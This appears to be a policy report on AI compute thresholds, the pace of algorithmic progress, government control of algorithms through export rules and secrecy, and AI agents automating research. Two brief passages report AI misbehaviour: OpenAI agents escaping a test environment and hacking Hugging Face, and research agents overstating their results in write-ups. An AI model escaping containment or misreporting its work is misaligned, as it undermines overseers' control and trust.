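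The rate also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of perhaps 20-fold on small computers over those 11 years, which is only 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed takes more than eight years to fall tenfold. A threefold rate therefore describes large runs better than small ones. The slower rate at small scale is reassuring for a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP only if the dangerous models of the future are very small.

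The *Rosetta Stone* study (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the yearly fall at about sixfold. It first has to compare models that took different tests. The statistical model gives each AI model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, and predicts the score as

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% and α_b is the steepness for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks puts them all on one scale, on which researchers can then compare how much compute models of similar capability used.

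The single scale is convenient but hides specialisation. On a coding benchmark, the fit overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's score and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A regulator worried about hacking needs to know how quickly the cost of hacking is falling, and developers who concentrate on code may reduce it faster than average.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), which uses more recent models, from 2023 to 2025, and includes training after pretraining. For each level of capability, Scher took the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to their compute over time. Weighting the levels by judgement gave a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed, and taking the median gave 16-fold. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% interval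 from twofold to 200-fold.

Catch-up progress measures how little compute a follower needs to reach a capability that already exists. It is the right measure for estimating how long a threshold will keep a known danger under supervision. But the estimate also reflects distillation and tuning to familiar tests, so the rate at which leaders find better methods is probably lower.

| Yearly fall | Basis | Time for a tenfold fall | What 10^25 FLOP becomes after three years |
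|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 3.7×10^23 FLOP |
| 6-fold | *Rosetta Stone* | 1.3 years | 4.6×10^22 FLOP |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 10 months | 2.4×10^21 FLOP |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted mean | 7 months | 4.6×10^19 FLOP |

The last row is a reason to doubt that progress near 60-fold a year can continue for long. GPT-4 probably took somewhat more than 10^25 FLOP to train. After three years of 60-fold progress, somebody could match such a model with about the compute of the original Transformer experiments, and nobody has come close to that. A burst of rapid catching up over a year or so is much more plausible, and a year is long enough to weaken a threshold that a legislature revises only occasionally.

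Progress at the leading companies may have sped up too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The figures don't translate directly into a value for g, because more compute would also reduce perplexity. OpenAI also measured perplexity on its own code, so extra training on similar code could explain some of the fall. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that the old threefold rate applies to 2026.

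### Whether a threshold is still a useful filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably pick out the wrong models. One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released seven months earlier.

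The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This gives about 3.8×10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7×10^23 for Llama, so Llama, the better model, took about a fifth as much compute. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered only Falcon.

Hooker would prefer a threshold that changes as the field does, such as one set to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, but they want the threshold only as a first filter. On this view, covering Falcon unnecessarily matters little because an evaluation would soon show that it was harmless. Missing a dangerous model is the serious error, since a model below the threshold is never evaluated. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore works only if regulators keep the threshold low enough to catch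 the most dangerous models, and Hooker is right that a fixed threshold will not do this for long.

Lowering a compute threshold brings in more models. In April 2025, when Kumar and Manning wrote their forecast, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, with each year adding more than the year before. They assumed that compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023.

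The two trends don't cancel out. Suppose a company's training compute grows 4.1-fold a year while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls sixfold a year. A company that starts at 10^24 FLOP crosses the EU's threshold after about 20 months, possibly with an unremarkable model. A capability that initially requires 10^26 FLOP can be trained below the same threshold after about 15 months. The regulator then has more models to supervise and can still miss one with the dangerous capability.

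Kumar and Manning propose instead to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 3×10^26 FLOP, the rule would apply above 3×10^25. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. If developers stopped increasing their runs, the threshold would stop rising, and better methods would let increasingly capable models fall below it, as they do with a fixed threshold. A regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, and most companies keep the size of their runs secret.

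### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used at most 10^26 FLOP, and that "in many cases they used considerably less." According to a clarification quoted in backslashN's thread on the forum LessWrong, the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The disclosure matters more for SB 53 than any estimate of g, because California's lawmakers chose 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for identifying frontier models.

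Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone might miss capable models, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

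That belief is hard to check, and Anthropic may not be unusual. Epoch AI's very speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, 6.6×10^25 FLOP, is also below California's threshold.

SB 53 may still apply to such a company, because a single model above 10^26 FLOP makes its developer a frontier developer. Anthropic would qualify if Vladimir Nesov's guess that Claude Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP is right, or if it started another training run above the threshold. It would then be a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million. But most of the law's duties concern frontier models, so they would not extend to the company's models below the threshold.

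| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Does it apply to a smaller model from the same company? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No, although a company can choose to include it |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | No |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No |
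| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | All frontier developers for risk, large ones for the framework | Only if the statement also concerns a frontier model or the framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Yes for reports that the company broke the law; less clearly for other warnings |

If Anthropic had never begun to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, none of these duties would apply to it, however capable its models were.

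California closes part of the gap by adding the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes to that of a model's original training run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6×10^25 FLOP and then updates it three times, using 2×10^25 each time. The total is exactly 10^26 after the second update and exceeds the threshold after the third. Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pretraining existing models, which would make this kind of accumulation common. The count restarts at zero when a developer trains a new model from scratch, even if an earlier model wrote much of the training data.

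When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, California said the event did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the compute threshold. The law's definition of an incident would also have been an obstacle, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but it requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore not ensure that a similar attack had to be reported.

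The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Pho's newspaper that Newsom should have signed the earlier SB 1047. That bill defined a safety incident more broadly, so it might have required a report. But its main compute threshold was also 10^26 FLOP, so it would have had the same problem with an efficient model.

Anthropic's proposal to cut the threshold tenfold would restore some coverage temporarily. The cut would offset 2.1 years of progress at a rate of threefold a year, 15 months at sixfold a year and seven months at 60-fold a year. By Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, it would also roughly double the number of covered models by the end of 2028. The revenue test would exempt small companies from the heavier duties, which makes a low threshold easier to defend in California than in the EU.

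### Five advances under today's rules

The laws could still cover discovery if the organisations that find new methods happened to meet the legal criteria. The table below applies the rules as of December 2026 to the originators of five advances, as each was when it made its advance. It also applies a trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, a billion dollars in research spending, which is not law anywhere.

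| Advance and originator | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | China's filing rules | Billion-dollar AI research trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer: Google, 2017 | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Rotary embeddings: Zhuiyi, 2021 | No | No | Only for any public service that generated text | No |
| FlashAttention: Stanford and Buffalo, 2022 | No | No | No | No |
| Multi-head latent attention: DeepSeek, 2024 | Only the lighter duties, if it offered the model in the EU | No | Yes, for its public chatbot | Unclear |
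| Muon: Jordan's group, 2024 | No | No | No | No |

Google had revenue of more than $100 billion in 2017, but nobody had yet trained a model with close to 10^25 FLOP. The experiments behind the Transformer fell short of the EU's threshold by a factor of 250,000 and California's by a factor of 2.5 million. Of the rules in the table, only a company-based one might have covered Google. Its parent, Alphabet, spent about $17 billion on research and development that year, but how much went to AI is unknown. Even if the rule had covered Google, a regulator would have had to pick out one translation paper from hundreds of others and foresee what it would lead to.

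The laws would not have covered Stanford, whatever its revenue, because it had no frontier model, and their treatment of academic research would have protected it anyway. Jordan's group had neither a large model nor a company. A law that covered them would have to apply to people with a few chips, and so to a great many others.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model, which had 21 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token) and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. China's rules would have covered the company as a chatbot operator, but the assessment under those rules would have examined the chatbot's answers to sensitive questions. Those answers have nothing to do with multi-head latent attention, which changes how the model stores earlier tokens.

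The federal hacking test would also have missed all five, because none of the originators had a model with advanced hacking ability at the time.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that a threshold need not cover a method's inventor, as long as it covers whoever uses the method to build a dangerous model. Muon only partly supports this reply. Moonshot's first large-scale test of Muon, on a model of 16 billion parameters, took roughly 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's later Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24 FLOP, still below the EU's threshold, although it scored nearly as well as GPT-5. The Commission could designate such a model because of its abilities, and China could refuse to let its developer offer it to the public. California and New York would impose no duties on Moonshot until it trained a model with 17 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

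## Whether governments can restrict algorithms as knowledge

None of these AI laws stops a researcher from inventing a better optimiser and telling people about it. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to control the knowledge itself, by limiting who may learn a method, publish it or take it abroad. Governments have tried this with nuclear weapons and cryptography. It worked much better for nuclear weapons, mostly because bombs also need rare materials.

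### American export rules

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as goods. Technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as the settings for a step in chip manufacturing. A company may need a licence to send this information abroad. It may also need one to show the information to a foreign employee in the United States, because the rules treat that as an export to the employee's home country.

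Most AI research falls outside US export rules because of two exemptions. One covers anything published, including on a website that anyone can read. The other covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. If the Commerce Department put a training method on its control list, an engineer might need a licence to email it to a colleague in Beijing, but not to post it publicly online. Publishers of some encryption code may still have to notify the government.

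The exemptions reflect National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. Under this policy, the results of federally funded fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government is supposed to classify work it needs to keep secret.

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling a long list of emerging technologies, including deep learning, reinforcement learning and computer vision. The AI software control that followed in January 2020 covered only certain programs for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data.

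The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with a rule on model weights, or trained parameters. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions for some companies based in allied countries. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release could have exempted more closed models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

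Even in force, the rule would have controlled a file of numbers and not the method that produced it.

### Secrecy orders and classification

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure might harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, many on government-funded work.

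This power covers private inventors, but only those who apply for a patent. Google applied for one on the Transformer in May 2017 and published the paper the following month, so defence officials would have had only a few weeks to recognise its importance. An inventor who just posts a method online, as Jordan's group did with Muon, gives the patent office nothing to examine.

Classification covers even less private work. The government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. A company that accepts a classified contract also accepts secrecy for that work. But the leading AI companies fund most of their research themselves, so the government has no general power to classify their training methods.

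### Nuclear secrets and *The Progressive*

American law treats knowledge about nuclear weapons differently. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing or making them is "restricted data" from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home could break the law by describing it to a friend.

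The government tested this power in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified documents and interviews. In March, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily barred publication. He accepted that the article did not give building instructions, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner.

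The ban lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, its supporters found a detailed government report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator. When a Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter in September, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

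The appeals court never ruled, so it remains unclear whether the government can suppress information that a private person has worked out from public sources. The episode suggests that even a law of this strength can delay publication only until somebody else works out the same information. A judge could also easily see the danger in this field, but would find it much harder to see in a paper on optimisers.

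### Code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In the 1990s, two academics used this principle to challenge export rules on encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he would need an arms-export licence. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled two to one in his favour. It held that source code of this kind was a form of scientific expression, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced neither a firm deadline nor adequate court review.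 The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before any rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials allowed him to export a printed chapter containing code, but required a licence for the same kind of code in electronic form. In 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also does something when a computer runs it, the court said the government may regulate that function if it has an important reason and restricts no more speech than it needs to. The court didn't decide whether the export rules met this test, and sent the case back because the rules had changed.

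These decisions give the most protection to the kind of work that produces algorithmic advances. A paper explaining a training method is more clearly speech than a program is. Model weights are harder to classify as speech, because people cannot read them and use them almost entirely by running them. A compute cap would be easier to defend than a restriction on publishing weights, since it limits what people do with a machine but leaves them free to describe how it works. A government that wants to limit methods could therefore more easily defend regulating the training runs that use them, although that would not stop anyone from learning the methods.

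### The National Security Agency and academic cryptography

The closest precedent for restricting algorithms began in the mid-1970s, when the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its near-monopoly on American cryptography. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that others can tap. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT invented RSA, a practical system that still protects much of the internet.

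The NSA first tried to influence the funding by telling the National Science Foundation, which paid for some of the research, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no such law, but the foundation agreed to send research proposals to the NSA for technical comment.

In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference with papers on cryptography, and warned that presenting or publishing such papers might break the arms-export rules. He wrote as a private citizen, and a Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. Because of the letter, MIT temporarily stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper. At the conference in October, Hellman presented his students' papers for them because Stanford's lawyers worried that students would be more vulnerable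 than a professor in a legal fight. Nobody was prosecuted, and in 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that using the export rules to restrict such papers was unconstitutional.

The government then turned to secrecy orders. In 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for an encryption device, and another on a group of private inventors in Seattle for a voice scrambler. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

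By then the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, had started arguing publicly that open research could expose weaknesses in American codes and help other countries protect theirs. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's top lawyer. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but the author would make the final decision. Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary review was unnecessary and would harm research.

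For some years, researchers sent papers to the NSA, which objected to only a few. It had little reason to object to most of them and could not enforce its objections. In 1987 the NSA even helped lift a secrecy order that the Army had requested on an identification method by Shamir and two colleagues in Israel. They had already presented the method at conferences.

The weakness of voluntary review became clear in 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose papers Hellman had presented, had designed two fast ciphers at Xerox. Xerox submitted his paper for review, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. A reader of the paper gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. The NSA could do nothing further, and the review system fell out of use.

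Secrecy had not protected the central discovery either. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept the work secret until 1997, but by then the American versions had been public for two decades.

The United States had more success restricting products. Through much of the 1990s, companies could usually export browsers only with 40-bit keys, which have about 10^12 possible values, few enough for a determined student to search. The domestic versions used 128-bit keys, which have more than 10^38. Foreign programmers could read how to build strong encryption, and some built it, but the rules still delayed its spread in ordinary software until the government relaxed them in 2000. A rule on products can therefore slow the use of a publicly known method, at least while a few companies supply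 most of the products.

### The request of 2026

On 3 December 2026, the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also wanted the companies to confine future work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

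*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause, and it is unclear whether they all did. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), published on 8 December, reports that the NSA has since disputed these accounts. Two news organisations reported the request, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

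In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They were restricting access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a request to pause, and neither company promised to pause.

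Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people come to trust codes that survive attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the evidence supports her view that discoveries are hard to contain. OpenAI and Anthropic found cryptographic weaknesses independently, as GCHQ and the American academics had done with public-key cryptography.

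A delay can still be useful if defenders know how to use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to codes without these weaknesses, and plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Every month of secrecy gives other organisations time to do the same. There is no similar repair to make for a better training method, so if a government delayed one by six months, somebody would have to find another use for the time, such as testing the models the method makes possible.

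The situation in 2026 also differs from 1977 because the companies cooperate. They already dislike publishing valuable methods, and they depend on the government for contracts and for goodwill when they release models. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, officials can influence research at a few large companies without any legal power over ideas, and the public cannot easily check how they use that influence.

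### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, which would give the government legal power over their export. The notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The draft would ban a few exports outright, including AI systems that write and alter malicious software. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists two other bans, on the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data and on agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Other exports would need a licence. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the core technology of a large model would fall into this restricted group if the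 model meets any of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten best in the world.

Better training methods would gradually weaken the first test but not the third, which would always cover the ten top-ranked models. For these models, the controls cover weights, source code and other core parts, according to *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026). The draft also restricts know-how for designing advanced AI chips.

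The rules on agents come closer to regulating methods. One test covers planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps, do so with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. Another covers ways of coordinating 60 or more agents at once. Companies can check their technology against these thresholds, but the result depends on the model as well as the method. The same planning method might fall below the thresholds with one model and meet them with next year's, so an engineer couldn't always tell from the method whether exporting it needs a licence.

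The ministries would not restrict technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A company releasing a restricted technology as open source for the first time would need a licence, but would get one almost automatically. In an interview carried by state television, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry said it wants to support open-source development and maintain good conditions for international exchange, while keeping dangerous tools away from groups that might attack critical systems. It would also remove technologies from the list as they become outdated.

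There is also a practical reason for the exemption, since controls on work that foreign researchers have already read would mainly hurt Chinese companies that win users abroad with open models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit, but their open versions could keep circulating. ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, but it isn't exempt because Baidu has kept it closed. Foreigners may still use restricted models through apps and programming interfaces, because only the answers cross the border, not the technology. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export.

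Beijing could later block new open-source releases by refusing them a licence. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries finish the rules, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have done so, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese officials met in July with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's best models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a speech that month, and thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance them.

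China has shown that it can block the sale of an AI company, but blocking a sale doesn't remove what the company's engineers already know. Manus developed an AI agent in China, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion, Chinese authorities investigated the deal and prohibited it in April 2026. Manus announced in August that it would stay independent.

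### Why control worked better in some fields

Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons leaked repeatedly, even though the nuclear case is the usual argument that governments can contain dangerous knowledge. Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of an American bomb in 1945. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information, and in about three years they produced a credible design. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and the main obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium.

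| Knowledge | Who held it | Who paid | Scarce physical input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon designs | Government laboratories | The state | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Designs leaked, but few countries built bombs |
| Academic cryptography, 1970s | Universities and some companies | Public grants and employers | None | Researchers kept publishing |
| AI-found weaknesses in codes, 2026 | At least two companies | Mostly the companies | Large computers, so far | Companies are withholding their methods |
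| Unpublished AI training methods | A few large companies | Mostly the companies | Large computers to exploit the methods fully | Secrecy holds until rivals catch up |
| Published AI training methods | Anyone who reads them | Companies, universities and individuals | Often only a few chips to test | American and Chinese export rules exempt them |

A method is harder to keep secret when more groups are capable of discovering it. If each rival independently has an even chance of discovering it within two years, the secret has a 71% chance of lasting one year with one rival and a 3% chance with ten. Leaks and copying reduce these chances further. A government that wants lasting secrecy therefore needs a field with very few capable groups, and AI has many more than nuclear weapons research had in 1945.

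Public funding gives a government a second way to control research. It can require secrecy in a contract before the work starts, vet the staff and prosecute those who disclose secrets. The NSA lacked this control over most academic cryptographers, because they received their grants on the understanding that they would publish openly. Governments also mostly lack it in AI, where companies pay for the research and many of the people who understand it are foreign citizens. A government could gain this control by funding frontier research itself, but it would have to persuade leading researchers to accept secrecy, and it would still not control those who didn't join.

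Governments have the best chance of restricting an algorithm when using it requires physical inputs that few people have. A method that helps mainly on huge computers resembles a bomb design, because few people who read about it can make full use of it. The Muon optimizer is closer to RSA encryption, which anyone who read the paper could use. No American or Chinese control on knowledge would have stopped Muon's inventors from publishing it.

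## What changes when AI systems do the research

A few people with a few chips developed the Muon optimizer, and no regulator would have known to watch them. AI agents could make discoveries by small groups more common by letting anyone who rents an agent search for better methods. But if a successful search comes to need thousands of agents and experiments running at once, such discoveries could become rarer, and a rule on the largest companies would cover a far larger share of algorithmic advances than it would today.

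### What research agents can do

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

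Agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% doesn't mean agents can do nearly half of all research. OpenAI's staff still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

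Coming up with the idea matters most for who originates advances. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of whether models can do this. Human researchers had recently published Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen the paper to invent something as good, giving them thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments.

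An agent's score is the share of the human method's gain that its own method achieves. If the human method raised a result from 50 to 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would score 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models scored higher but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

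This tested only one method, and the agents might do better on another. But a lack of chips probably doesn't explain the failure. At $2 an hour, $2,000 rents an H100 for 1,000 hours. Running at full speed, the chip could repeat the original Transformer experiments 90 times in that time. A small group that rents the same agents today would still have to supply most of the good ideas itself.

Agents can speed up research considerably when people supply the ideas. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration,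 although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The public evidence for this estimate comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is only 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found stronger evidence in data that Anthropic redacted. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that Anthropic has sped up, but not by how much.

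The exact number matters because Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions:

- Capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI doing the research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

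In a filing for its planned share sale in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Brinsa reports a METR calculation that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 in August. Because the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 2.9, a threshold of exactly 2 leaves the company a lot of discretion over when to declare the threshold crossed.

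### Few companies or many

Whether agents concentrate discovery depends on what limits research. If experiments are the bottleneck, agents mainly help the owners of large computers, who can test the extra ideas that agents generate. If skilled labour is the bottleneck, cheap agents could let a small group do work that once required a large staff. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis that would help settle the question.

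Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments both matter. Let A be the combined compute-equivalent gain of a company's methods and C its training compute. The company's effective compute is A·C, so its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates, g_A + g_C. To double this sum while compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve faster than before by a factor of

2 + g_C / g_A.

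This number is 2.5 if compute had been growing half as fast as methods, and 3 if it had been growing equally fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

The next step concerns how the company finds its methods. If L is research labour and K is the compute available for experiments, Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to

L^½ · K^½.

With K fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that a speed-up of this size would currently take about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

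Other evidence suggests a smaller figure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) infers from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

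Cotra's formula also applies to comparisons between organisations. Suppose a large company has 100 times the staff of a small group and 10,000 times its experiment compute. Under the formula, the company is 1,000 times as productive at making discoveries. If agents multiply everyone's labour by ten, both become 3.2 times as productive (√10) and the ratio stays the same. But agents run on chips, and if the labour an organisation gets from them is proportional to the compute it owns, the company's labour advantage grows from 100-fold to 10,000-fold and its productivity advantage from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

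A regulator has to worry about the number of capable groups as well as their share of discoveries. If 1,000 small groups each found one useful method every ten years, together they would find 100 a year. With ten times the labour, they would find over 300 a year, even if the large companies' share of all discoveries did not fall. So research could become more concentrated while the number of discoveries outside the large companies also grew.

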